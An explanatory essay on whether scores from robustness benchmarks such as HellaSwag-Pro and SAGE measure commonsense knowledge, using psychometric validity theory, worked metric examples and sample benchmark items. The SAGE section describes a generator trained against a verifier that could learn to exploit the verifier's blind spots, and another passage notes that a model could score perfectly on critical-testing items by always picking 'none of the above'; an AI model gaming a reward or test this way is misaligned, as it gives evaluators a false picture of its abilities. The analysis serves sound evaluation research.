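# Construct validity of robustness benchmarks: whether scores on altered questions measure knowledge, consistent reasoning or flaws in the benchmark

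## What a robustness score is and what construct validity asks

A robustness benchmark is a test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its makers take questions that models tend to answer well, alter each one by a fixed rule, and count how often a model still answers correctly. They do this because a model may score well on familiar questions by having learned something about the world or by having learned what such questions and their answers usually look like. Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, concerns whether a test score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. Here, the conclusion is that a model that fails the altered questions lacks the knowledge it seemed to have.

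In one multiple-choice question, a woman walks up to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the model has to choose what happens next. In the correct ending, she stands and lifts the weight over her head. In the other three, she swings and lands in "her arms", pulls the barbell forward, or pulls on a rope attached to it.

This question is one of 70,000 that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *HellaSwag* to test commonsense inference. The right ending is the text that came next in the source, either a video caption or a passage from the how-to site WikiHow. A language model wrote the wrong endings, which explains oddities such as the swing into someone's arms. To keep a program from spotting the wrong endings by their style, Zellers and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings that it caught easily,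 and repeated the process with a new classifier. Human workers then removed generated endings that seemed realistic. The procedure targets annotation artifacts, which are patterns that human or machine writers leave in the options. A model can use these patterns to find the answer without using the context.

### Seven ways to alter one question

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,600 such questions, in English and Chinese, into 11,200 variants, seven for each original, with a separate rule for each type of variant. Qwen-Max, a language model from Alibaba, wrote 24,260 candidates, and human annotators cut them down to the final set.

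| Variant type | What changes | The barbell version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | The context and the right ending get new wording; the wrong endings stay | A woman approaches a weightlifting bar and grasps the metal rod | She rises and hoists the barbell |
| Reverse conversion | The old ending becomes the context, and the model picks what led up to it | She lifts the weight over her head; what came before? | She walked to a barbell and gripped the pole |
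| Causal inference | Context and ending merge, and the model picks the reason | Why does she lift the weight? | She is doing a weightlifting exercise |
| Sentence ordering | The sentences appear in shuffled order | Three numbered sentences | 2-1-3 |
| Scenario refinement | A small change in the context makes a formerly wrong ending right | She hesitates and decides against lifting | She swings and lands in "her arms" |
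| Negative transformation | The context ends in a negation, and the least plausible ending becomes right | "The lady will not ..." | Swings and lands in "her arms" |
| Critical testing | The new context rules out all four endings, and a fifth option appears | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout | None of the four is suitable |

The rules differ in how much of the original they keep. Scenario refinement keeps all four endings and changes only the context. Reverse conversion and causal inference need a full set of new wrong options as well as a different form of reasoning, and either change could lower a model's score. Sentence ordering can change even more, because when the original is short, the generator first adds sentences that continue the story, and the model then has to order events that were not in the original question. Even in restatement, the mildest of the seven,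 Li and colleagues reword only the right ending, which they say has the effect of "increasing the difficulty of identifying the correct answer", so it is not a neutral paraphrase.

They also sort the types by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks mental tasks from remembering up to creating. They class restatement and causal inference as understanding; reverse conversion, scenario refinement and negative transformation as applying; sentence ordering as analysing; and critical testing as evaluating. They argue that a model which understands everyday knowledge should be able to use it at all of these levels. The ranking is also a reason for caution, because a task higher on the scale may require skills that the original question did not.

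### Four scores from one set of answers

From a model's answers Li and colleagues compute four figures:

- Original accuracy: OA = originals answered correctly ÷ all originals
- Average robust accuracy: ARA = variants answered correctly ÷ all variants
- Robust loss accuracy: RLA = OA − ARA
- Consistent robust accuracy: CRA = original-variant pairs with both answers correct ÷ all pairs

For CRA, each variant forms a pair with its original, so an original with seven variants is counted seven times. An invented example with three originals, each with two variants, shows how the figures relate.

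| Question | Original | Restatement | Negative transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbell | right | right | wrong |
| Bicycle | right | right | wrong |
| Kettle | wrong | right | wrong |

The model answers two of three originals correctly, so OA is 66.7%. It answers three of six variants correctly, so ARA is 50% and RLA is 16.7 percentage points. Both answers are right in two of the six pairs (the restated barbell and the restated bicycle), so CRA is 33.3%. The model gets every restatement right and every negation wrong, but the ARA of 50% doesn't show this. Only a separate score for each variant type would.

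If only the model's answer to the negated kettle question changed, from wrong to correct, ARA would rise to 66.7% and RLA would fall to zero. Someone who looked only at RLA would think the model was fully robust, although it would still fail the negated version of both questions it first got right. Its gains on the kettle question would cancel those losses. CRA would stay at 33.3%, because a correct variant doesn't count when the model got the original wrong.

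A weakness of CRA is that it can never exceed OA, so a model that answers few originals correctly must have a low CRA however consistent it is. Dividing CRA by OA removes this effect when all originals have the same number of variants. In the example the result is one half, which means the model correctly answered half of the variants whose originals it got right.

### How a program reads the model's choice

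A multiple-choice score depends on what counts as choosing. Two methods are common, and HellaSwag-Pro uses both.

Log-likelihood scoring takes the ending with the highest probability under the model as its answer, without the model writing anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a test program can calculate how probable each ending is as a continuation of the context. This method favors short endings, because each further word multiplies the probability by a number below one. A four-word ending with a probability of 0.2 for each word comes to 0.0016, while an eight-word ending with 0.3 for each word comes to less than 0.0001, even though each of its words is more likely. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length of the ending corrects for this, and the eight-word ending then scores higher. Li and colleagues report accuracy with a length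 correction of this kind.

In generation scoring, the prompt lists all the options, the model writes a reply, and the program looks for the chosen option in the text. The model can compare the options and reason in writing before choosing one. But the program may mark a correct choice as wrong if it is in an unexpected format.

Li and colleagues apply log-likelihood scoring to open models, whose probabilities anyone can compute, when the prompt contains only the question. They use generation scoring when the prompt calls for step-by-step reasoning or translation. They mention the log-likelihood method only for open models, so comparing an open model with a closed one on the question alone probably also means comparing two scoring methods.

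The choice of scoring method can also favour some variant types over others. "None of the above four options are suitable" makes sense to a reader who can see four options. In the usual HellaSwag set-up for log-likelihood scoring, the model is given only the context, so that sentence is an improbable continuation of "The lady" whatever the model has learned about barbells. The negated barbell question has a grammatical problem. Its right answer begins with "swings", which cannot follow "will not", while two of the wrong options begin with "bend" and "adjust", which can. A method that rewards the most probable continuation therefore favours a wrong answer because of grammar, which has nothing to do with common sense. An audit of the items would show how many other negated questions share this fault.

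All of these scores need a baseline. Random guessing is right 25% of the time with four options and 20% of the time in critical testing, which has five. Averaged over the seven types, a guesser would reach an ARA of about 24.3%. CRA requires both answers in a pair to be right, which a guesser would achieve in 6.25% of four-option pairs and about 6.1% of pairs overall. Li and colleagues list the random CRA as 0.0015%. That number matches the chance of guessing an original and all seven of its variants correctly with four options each (0.25 to the eighth power), and it is too low a baseline for CRA as their formula defines it.

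### From a score to a claim about knowledge

These figures are only counts of right answers, and treating them as measures of knowledge is an interpretation. Li and colleagues interpret them this way when they describe CRA as "reflecting the LLM's genuine understanding of the knowledge". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *SAGE*, a later project that generates the seven variant types automatically, when they attribute a model's failures on negated questions to a weakness in its "knowledge capabilities".

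Psychologists faced the same problem of inferring an attribute from a score long before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that testers need construct validation when no external criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the attribute. Commonsense knowledge is such an attribute, because nobody can list all of it and no independent record shows whether a given model has it.

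Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. If X measures ambition, its scores should correlate with students' career aims, and a financial threat should not have the same effect as a failed exam. If it measures anxiety, friends should rate high scorers as tense. Such findings strengthen one interpretation by weakening its competitors, but in Cronbach and Meehl's view they never prove it correct.

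They add that how people arrive at their answers can change what a low score means. If students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, their low scores are poor evidence of weak mathematics. A central worry about robustness benchmarks is that a language model may likewise score low because it misreads questions, for example by overlooking a "not".

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, stressed that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. He named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which can make them too low or too high. For example, a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading lowers the scores of poor readers who know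 the subject, while unintended clues in the wording or format let some people answer correctly without that knowledge.

The original HellaSwag can be criticised as too narrow because it tests everyday knowledge only by asking what happens next. Seven variant types widen the coverage, but each also requires other skills, such as handling a negation or recognising that no option fits. Widening the test can therefore make its scores depend partly on these skills as well as on everyday knowledge.

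Whether such a demand is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of a broader ability that some educators call mathematical power. Similarly, trouble with "not" distorts a measure of what a model knows about barbells, but it should lower a score for reliable reasoning about them. Li and colleagues refer to both knowledge and robust reasoning, and much of the dispute over robustness scores is about which of the two a score is supposed to represent.

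Messick's terms do not fit a drop in accuracy exactly, because irrelevant variance, strictly speaking, affects some test takers more than others. A difficulty shift, in which the alteration simply makes a question harder, might lower every model's score by the same amount. The ranking of the models would then stay the same, but RLA would not be a valid measure of fragility, because part of the drop would come from the questions.

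*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of evidence that help separate an attribute from the method of testing it. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same attribute. Discriminant evidence is the lack of a strong correlation between tests of attributes that should differ. If models' scores on negated commonsense questions correlated more strongly with their scores on negated arithmetic questions than with their scores on other commonsense questions, the negated questions would seem to measure mainly how well models handle negation.

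In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to language models. They define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. They point out that most benchmark tasks also require other abilities, such as following instructions or producing a required format. These unmeasured subtasks can confound the score, so they recommend measuring them separately. For HellaSwag-Pro, that would mean, among other things, checking whether a model can handle "will not" or "none of the above" in questions whose content it certainly knows.

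### Three readings of a low robustness score

When a model does well on the original questions and badly on the variants, there are three possible explanations, and each leads us to expect different results from further tests.

The model may never have had usable knowledge of what people do with barbells, and may have answered the original question correctly by luck, by recalling a similar text or by following a pattern in the options. If so, its failures should cluster around particular questions. A model that fails the negated barbell question should tend to fail the causal and reversed versions too, and should do badly when asked about the underlying fact directly. Stating the fact in the prompt should help. If a pattern in the options produced the original success, the model should often still pick the right ending without the context. A model with no relevant knowledge and no other preference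 among the options should score close to chance.

Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge but use it inconsistently. Its failures should then depend more on the form of the question than on its content, so the same model could be right about the barbell in one form and wrong in another. It should answer the direct question correctly. Worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason in writing, should recover many of the lost answers, and harmless changes of wording should sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. Measurements of the model's internal activity might show traces of the right answer even when the output is wrong. Inconsistent use of knowledge could also explain scores far below 25%. In negative transformation, three of the four endings describe things the woman might sensibly do. A model that overlooks the "not" will score close to zero because it can tell sensible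 endings from absurd ones and will nearly always choose a sensible one.

The remaining possibility is that the variants are at fault. They may be harder than the originals, have wrong labels or have more than one defensible answer. The scenario refinement of the barbell question seems to be an example. After the woman decides against lifting, the official answer has her swing and land in "her arms". Pulling the barbell forward counts as an error, though it seems at least as sensible. If faults like this are common, careful human readers should disagree with the official answers, and removing the bad items should shrink the drop. If added difficulty is the cause, models should do about as badly on unaltered questions of equal difficulty. Flaws can also raise scores. If a variant's wrong options stand out by their length or style, a model can answer correctly without the knowledge, and a benchmark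 with many such variants will make models look more robust than they are.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. It might lack the fact behind the kettle question, overlook the "not" in the barbell question and be marked wrong on another question because of an incorrect label. Each of these would lower its ARA by the same amount.

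## Theoretical arguments on whether a failed variant shows missing knowledge

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered a commonsense question correctly but failed variants of it, including a reversed one. Li and colleagues inferred that it "has not fully grasped the commonsense knowledge behind the question". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that genuinely understands a piece of everyday knowledge can answer questions about it in different reasoning forms.
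2. Each variant is a question about the same knowledge as its original, in a different form.
3. The model answers the original correctly and a variant incorrectly.
4. Therefore, the model does not genuinely understand that knowledge.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, and the third is simply a test result. The other two are harder to defend.

Premise 1 depends on what "can" means. If it means that the model will answer correctly every time, people fail the standard too. Li and colleagues tested three crowd workers on 50 originals and their 350 variants, and the workers got about 4% of the originals and 3% of the variants wrong. Few people would conclude that the workers lacked common sense about those questions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model while overlooking people's mistakes.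 If "can" means only that the model is capable of answering correctly under good conditions, one wrong answer doesn't contradict the premise.

Premise 2 holds only if the model has everything else it needs to answer the variant correctly. Li and colleagues argue that the variants are no harder than the originals because people do equally well on both. But the crowd workers had everyday knowledge and could also understand negation. Their scores show that someone with both abilities can answer the variants, but not whether everyday knowledge alone is enough.

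### What the variants add

Li and colleagues describe several variant types as each testing a particular skill. For example, they say that negative transformation tests "robustness to negation, a known challenge for LLMs".

A model can know the most sensible ending to the barbell story without knowing the least sensible one, which the negated version requires. Ordinary text is also poor preparation for this task, because people usually deny things that someone might expect, as in "the lady will not lift the weight", and rarely deny something as unlikely as her swinging and landing in her own arms.

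Sentence ordering requires the model to turn a sequence of events into a string of digits such as 2-1-3. A model could know that people walk to a barbell before they lift it and still write the wrong digits. The "none of the above" option in critical testing changes the standard for a right answer. In the original question, the model only has to find the best of four endings, even if none is very good. In critical testing, it also has to decide whether the best ending is good enough, and the original question gives no threshold for that.

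Premise 2 is most plausible for restatement, which adds little beyond vocabulary, such as "hoists" for "lifts". For the other types, a low score has at least two possible causes. A model might have learned the facts behind 90% of the questions but handle negation correctly only half the time. Ignoring guesses, it would answer about 45% of negated questions correctly. A second model might handle negation perfectly but have learned the facts behind only 45% of the questions, and answer many of the originals by following patterns in the options. The two models could have the same OA and the same score on negation, although only the second lacks much of the knowledge.

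### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does on a particular occasion (its performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, a listener who can't follow a long nested sentence may know the grammar but lack the working memory to process it.

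Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish between performance and competence in machines too. He draws on studies of infants, who look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they know something about gravity, and that they may drop their toys because of poor motor control.

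Even given this distinction, failure is good evidence of missing competence when researchers have dealt with the obvious obstacles. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he still failed to acquire its syntax. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. He finds that neither limits on people's eyesight nor limits on the networks' answer options explain the difference. Li and colleagues say they did not investigate why accuracy falls on the variants.

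In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the possible objection that only a mind can have competence. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a missing capacity.

A model may fail a variant because it has too little computation available. One experimental model, which refines its answer in repeated internal steps, had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. It chose "jars" when given few steps but correctly chose "glow sticks" when given more. A model can also contain a sound mechanism that another process disrupts. Small networks that had learned a general method for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) still made errors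 because of answers they had memorised earlier. Similar interference might make models overlook a "not". On HellaSwag-Pro's negated questions they averaged about 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Auxiliary task demands

Psychologists use the term "task demand" for a requirement unrelated to the capacity being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish task demands from difficulty in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic more difficult, whereas putting the same sums into word problems adds the task demand of reading.

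Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and measured each ability in two ways. For grammar, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to a correct and an incorrect sentence. They also prompted it with both sentences and asked for the number of the better one. Models generally scored lower when prompted. For analogies between number patterns and for trick questions, they compared how models did when choosing from given answers and when writing their own.

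The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models, and statistical tests supported this for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. In a separate test on analogies and word prediction, the method with fewer demands also revealed ability earlier in a single model's training. A small model's low score may therefore partly reflect the testing method.

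It is uncertain how far this result applies to robustness benchmarks, because Hu and Frank kept the underlying task and changed how it was measured, whereas most variant types change the task. If extra demands had the same effect in robustness benchmarks, RLA should shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between RLA and size, and in the Llama 3 series RLA rose from 19.3 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model to 24.2 in the 70-billion one. This counts against a simple version of the explanation. But small models also answer fewer of the original questions correctly, so they have less accuracy to lose, and a larger model that overlooks a "not" may do worse because it is better at recognising sensible endings.

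Researchers can disagree about which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which ABC changes to ABE and the model must change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that accuracy fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Whether negation meets the second condition depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge or reasoning.

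### Knowledge as reliable use

A defender of premise 1 can reply that knowledge isn't knowledge in the sense that matters if it only helps answer one form of question. If someone can complete the barbell story but can't say why the woman is lifting or what she might do if she changed her mind, we would suspect they had merely learned the story.

Some philosophers tie capability and understanding to reliable use in this way. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", in a technical sense they define for models. James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine understanding*. Scenario refinement tests this ability, because it changes one detail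 and the model has to work out what follows. On Woodward's account, the extra skill this requires is part of understanding and not an obstacle to measuring it.

Some machine-learning researchers include robustness in their definitions of capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if a model's average performance stays well above a baseline and survives minor changes in the meaning of the question or prompt. This definition supports Li and colleagues' inference when a question is restated but not when it is negated, because negation reverses the meaning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions. By that definition, a single failure, such as GPT-4o's on the reversed question, would be too little evidence that a capability is missing.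 Failure on most reversed questions would show a weakness, though perhaps in reasoning backwards rather than in knowledge.

The reply works if the claim is that a model can't reliably use what it knows, but it does not show that the information is absent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or similar steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Li and colleagues' prompting experiments suggest that much of the knowledge was latent. The open models' average ARA rose from about 45% when the prompt contained only the question to about 65% when it included three worked examples and called for step-by-step reasoning in English. Three examples can't supply the facts needed to answer 1,600 questions. However, the scoring method changed along with the prompt, and examples can teach a model how to spot the answer as well as how to reason.

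### What passing every variant would show

Li and colleagues also argue that correct answers demonstrate a robust understanding, because varied reasoning forms stop models from relying on superficial patterns.

Critical testing is a clear counterexample. The option "None of the above four options are suitable" appears only in this variant type and is always the right answer. A model could get a perfect score by choosing this option whenever it appeared, without using any knowledge of everyday life. Worked examples in the prompt could teach it to do so.

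Correct answers to an original and all seven of its variants are more convincing, since a guesser would almost never get all eight right. Neither ARA nor CRA gives the share of originals for which a model gets all eight right, so measuring it would require a separate score.

Even that score would not rule out memorisation. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and is right on 83% of the test inputs. EQUATION uses Newton's laws and is right on 76%, because it ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP understands more if understanding consists in test performance, but EQUATION understands more if it depends on what the program contains, because EQUATION represents the relationship between time and distance. Millière and Rathkopf likewise deny that a huge table of memorised sums is competence at addition,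 since it couldn't handle new sums. A model that had trained on the HellaSwag-Pro questions might resemble such a table. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the general point that high scores can reflect such contamination as well as real generalisation.

Success is stronger evidence when familiar patterns favour a wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of invented languages but no example outputs. The rules conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text, yet for every rule at least one model showed clear evidence of following it. Zimmerman and colleagues see this as evidence of abstraction, though not of human-like understanding. By the same logic, a right answer to a well-made negated question is good evidence that the model took account of the "not" and could tell sensible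 endings from absurd ones. A wrong answer is harder to interpret because either ability may have failed.

A model that answered every variant correctly would still fit more than one description. The same observations can support different predictions about new cases, a classic puzzle about induction that Reynolds (2026) applies to benchmarks in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Eight correct answers could mean that a model knows what people do with barbells, or only that it can answer multiple-choice questions about barbells in eight formats. More questions made by the same rules would not show which is true, but asking the model to advise a beginner at a gym might.

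### Agreement and joint correctness

Consistent robust accuracy (CRA) measures joint correctness rather than consistency, despite its name. Suppose a model chooses "pulls the barbell forward" in both the original question and the restatement, where that ending is unchanged. Its answers agree, but the pair adds nothing to CRA because both are wrong. A model that always made such errors would be perfectly consistent but have a CRA of zero.

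Two hypothetical models illustrate what CRA does not measure. Each percentage is a share of original-variant pairs, and every original question has the same number of variants.

| Outcome or score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 40% | 40% |
| Only the original right | 0% | 30% |
| Only the variant right | 0% | 30% |
| Both answers wrong | 60% | 0% |
| OA | 40% | 70% |
| ARA | 40% | 70% |
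| RLA | 0 points | 0 points |
| CRA | 40% | 40% |
| Both right or both wrong | 100% | 40% |

Models A and B have the same CRA and RLA. But Model A gets either both forms of a question right or both wrong, as we would expect if it knew some facts and lacked others. Model B often gets one form right and the other wrong, which fits inconsistent use of knowledge.

Some of the agreement in the last row arises by chance. If success on the variant were unrelated to success on the original, the expected agreement would be OA × ARA + (1 − OA) × (1 − ARA), which is 52% for Model A and 58% for Model B. Model A's actual agreement is far above the expected value, while Model B's is below it.

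Two wrong answers can also contradict each other, as when a model chooses the ending where the woman pulls the barbell forward in one form of the question and the ending where she pulls on a rope in the other. For restatement, a program can check whether the model chose the same wrong ending twice, but the options for causal inference are all new, so someone would have to judge whether two wrong answers reflect the same mistaken belief.

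The four possible outcomes also mean that CRA cannot be less than OA + ARA − 100%. Li and colleagues report a human OA of 95.99% and a human ARA of 96.92%, so the human CRA should be at least 92.91%, but they report 91.03%. Either they calculated one of the three figures differently or one is wrong, so the human baseline may be unreliable.

### The steps from a score to a claim

The psychometrician Michael Kane developed a method for checking arguments of this kind. The tester states the intended conclusion, breaks the reasoning into steps and looks for evidence for each one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, lists four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the method to machine learning and add a separate step for the theoretical meaning of a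 score, which they call conceptualisation. Applied to HellaSwag-Pro, the steps look like this:

| Step | Inference | Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The outputs justify the reported OA, ARA and CRA | The labels are right, and the program reads each choice correctly | Manual checks; the same questions under both scoring methods |
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new variants made by the same rules | The variants are a fair and large enough sample, and the model did not train on them | Margins of error; fresh variants, some from a different generator |
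| Conceptualisation | The drop shows missing knowledge | The variants require the same knowledge, are no harder and add no skill that the model lacks | Direct questions about the facts; separate tests of negation and ordering; controls for difficulty; measurements inside the model |
| Extrapolation | The model will show the same gaps in ordinary use | Failures on the test go together with failures elsewhere | Open-ended questions; realistic tasks |
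| Implications | Developers should train the model on more everyday facts | Missing facts are the cause, and training is a good remedy | A comparison of extra training with better prompting |

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failing span can break the connection. For the claim about missing knowledge, conceptualisation looks like the weakest step. They discuss a similar inference from failure in sociology, where researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. The best prediction of school grades scored only 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Before concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable, one would have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the families. Someone who infers missing knowledge from failed variants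 likewise has to rule out that the model failed because it lacked the additional skills the variants require.

An experiment could do this by supplying what the model may lack. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, compares accuracy on a task alone with accuracy when the prompt provides correct or false answers to the steps the task depends on. For the negated barbell question, one prompt could state what people normally do with a barbell, and another could explain that the right answer is the least likely action. Neither prompt should give away the answer. Missing knowledge would be the better explanation if only the first prompt helped, and trouble with negation would be if only the second did.

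Freiesleben argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that a claim about a capability also needs a theory of how that capability relates to others. For commonsense knowledge, such a theory might predict which types of variant should be easy for a model that knows the relevant facts, and which should depend more on its ability to handle negation or ordering.

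Reynolds points out that two well-supported inferences do not always form a chain, because they may concern different systems or tasks. For example, an audit might show that the labels in HellaSwag-Pro are sound, and a separate experiment might show that a model other than GPT-4o handles negation well in arithmetic. Even if both findings were correct, they would not show that GPT-4o failed a commonsense variant because it lacked the knowledge.

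## Manual and automated audits of the variants

If a variant is a bad question, a model's failure to answer it correctly is not evidence about the model's knowledge. Auditors look for bad questions by reading the variants, or a sample of them, and judging whether each one is sound, or by training a program to make that judgement.

### What an audit checks

For *SAGE*, their automated successor to HellaSwag-Pro, Li and colleagues went through the review records of the earlier benchmark and derived three criteria. A variant is valid only if it meets all of them:

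- **Type compliance:** The variant tests the same knowledge as the original and follows the rule for its type. A "restated" barbell question in which the woman lifts a suitcase would fail.
- **Label correctness:** The option marked as right is right. A scenario refinement would fail if the woman still had every reason to lift the barbell but the official answer had her pull it forward.
- **Answer uniqueness:** Exactly one option is right, and the others are neither duplicates nor beside the point. A causal question would fail if its options included both "she is exercising" and "she is training for a competition".

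Even an item that Li and colleagues chose as an illustration fails the first criterion. They print seven variants of a question from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, and describe each variant as adhering to its constraints. The original asks what kind of business Jacques, Hedwig and Reyes should form if they want to sell shares to the public, and the answer is a corporation. The sentence-ordering variant should present its four sentences in shuffled order, but they are already in the only sensible order among the options, 1-2-3-4.

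The reversed variant of the same question states that Jacques, Hedwig and Reyes should form a corporation and asks for the likely context. Only the right option mentions the three names, while the other options are all about "a family business", so a model could match the names without knowing what a corporation is. None of the criteria covers this problem. They also do not cover difficulty or grammar, so the negated barbell question, in which "will not" is followed by "swings", could pass an audit of this kind.

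### Human review in HellaSwag-Pro

Human reviewers kept 11,200 (46%) of the 24,260 variants that Qwen-Max wrote for HellaSwag-Pro. Li and colleagues report variants that did not fit their definitions, questions with several right options, wrong options that were too easy to dismiss, and unusable contexts, particularly in scenario refinement. More than 46% of the variants may have been sound, because the final set has exactly seven for each original, and reviewers may have dropped good variants when another variant of the same original failed.

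Li and colleagues then checked 100 of the 11,200 variants against the reviewers' guidelines and found that 95 complied. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, so roughly 250 to 1,250 of all the variants might violate the guidelines. The sample included only about 14 variants of each type, too few to determine which types the noncompliant variants belong to.

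The reviewers could see the official answer while they judged a variant, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. The crowd workers who provided the human baseline had to choose an answer themselves, so their results are a better test of the labels. They agreed with the official answers on about 97% of 350 variants. This evidence depends on the options having been shuffled beforehand, because the guidelines for four of the seven types put the right option first.

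Together, the checks make it unlikely that wrong labels explain most of the drop on HellaSwag-Pro. Even if 11% of the variants were faulty, they could lower a model's ARA by at most 11 points, but the larger Llama 3 model lost 24. The crowd workers did about as well on the variants as on the originals, which suggests that the variants are no harder for people, though they could still be harder for models.

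### How SAGE writes and checks variants

Human annotation for HellaSwag-Pro cost about $7,064. Li and colleagues put the cost of the SAGE experiments at about $284. They replaced both the large model that wrote the variants and most of the human review with two small models: a generator, VariantGen, and a verifier, VariantQual. Both start from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

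1. **Prepare the review records.** Each record contains an original question, a variant, its type and a mark of 1 or 0 for each criterion. Multiplying the three marks gives the overall verdict, so a single 0 makes the variant invalid.
2. **Train the verifier.** From 10,096 such records, VariantQual learns to output 1 for a valid variant and 0 for an invalid one.
3. **Train the generator by imitation.** VariantGen learns to reproduce 5,039 variants that human reviewers had accepted.
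4. **Train the generator by reward.** VariantGen writes eight candidates for each question and type, and the verifier's 1 or 0 is the reward. Training then makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. **Generate and filter.** VariantGen writes variants, and the verifier discards those it judges invalid, until there are 2,400 of each type, or 16,800 in all.

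In the fourth step, each candidate's effect on the generator depends on how the other candidates did. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the candidate's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight candidates pass, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted candidate gets a value of +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. If all eight pass, every value is zero and the rewards don't change the generator. A penalty also keeps the generator from moving too far from its imitation-trained version.

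This design is risky because the same verifier supplies the reward, filters the benchmark and measures the generator's success. If the verifier tends to miss variants with two correct options, those variants would receive the full reward, and the generator would learn to write more of them. They would also pass the filter and raise the reported pass rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generator "may exploit verifier-specific blind spots".

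The reward stage raised the pass rate only from 90.53% to 91.80%, or about seven more variants in a test set of 561. The generator therefore can't have gained many extra passes by exploiting the verifier, although it could have replaced some sound variants with faulty ones that also pass. Faulty variants can also pass for reasons unrelated to reward training. The generator and verifier share a starting point and learn from the same project's annotations, and the filter accepts any error the verifier misses.

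### How strict the verifier is

The verifier matched the human verdict on 90.21% of 1,124 variants that were not in its training data. It accepted 94.5% of the valid variants (its recall). Li and colleagues do not state how many invalid variants it rejected, but readers can calculate this from their other figures.

One of these figures is the AUC, or area under the curve, which measures how well a program separates two groups. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. When the program gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is simply an average:

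AUC = (share of valid variants accepted + share of invalid variants rejected) ÷ 2

With an AUC of 79.1% and a recall of 94.5%, the verifier rejects 2 × 79.1 − 94.5 = 63.7% of invalid variants and accepts the other 36.3%.

The calculation assumes that Li and colleagues computed the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts. The counts reconstructed below support this assumption, because they reproduce the reported accuracy, recall, AUC and F1 score (which combines recall with the share of accepted variants that are valid).

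| Human verdict | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 914 | 53 | 967 |
| Invalid | 57 | 100 | 157 |

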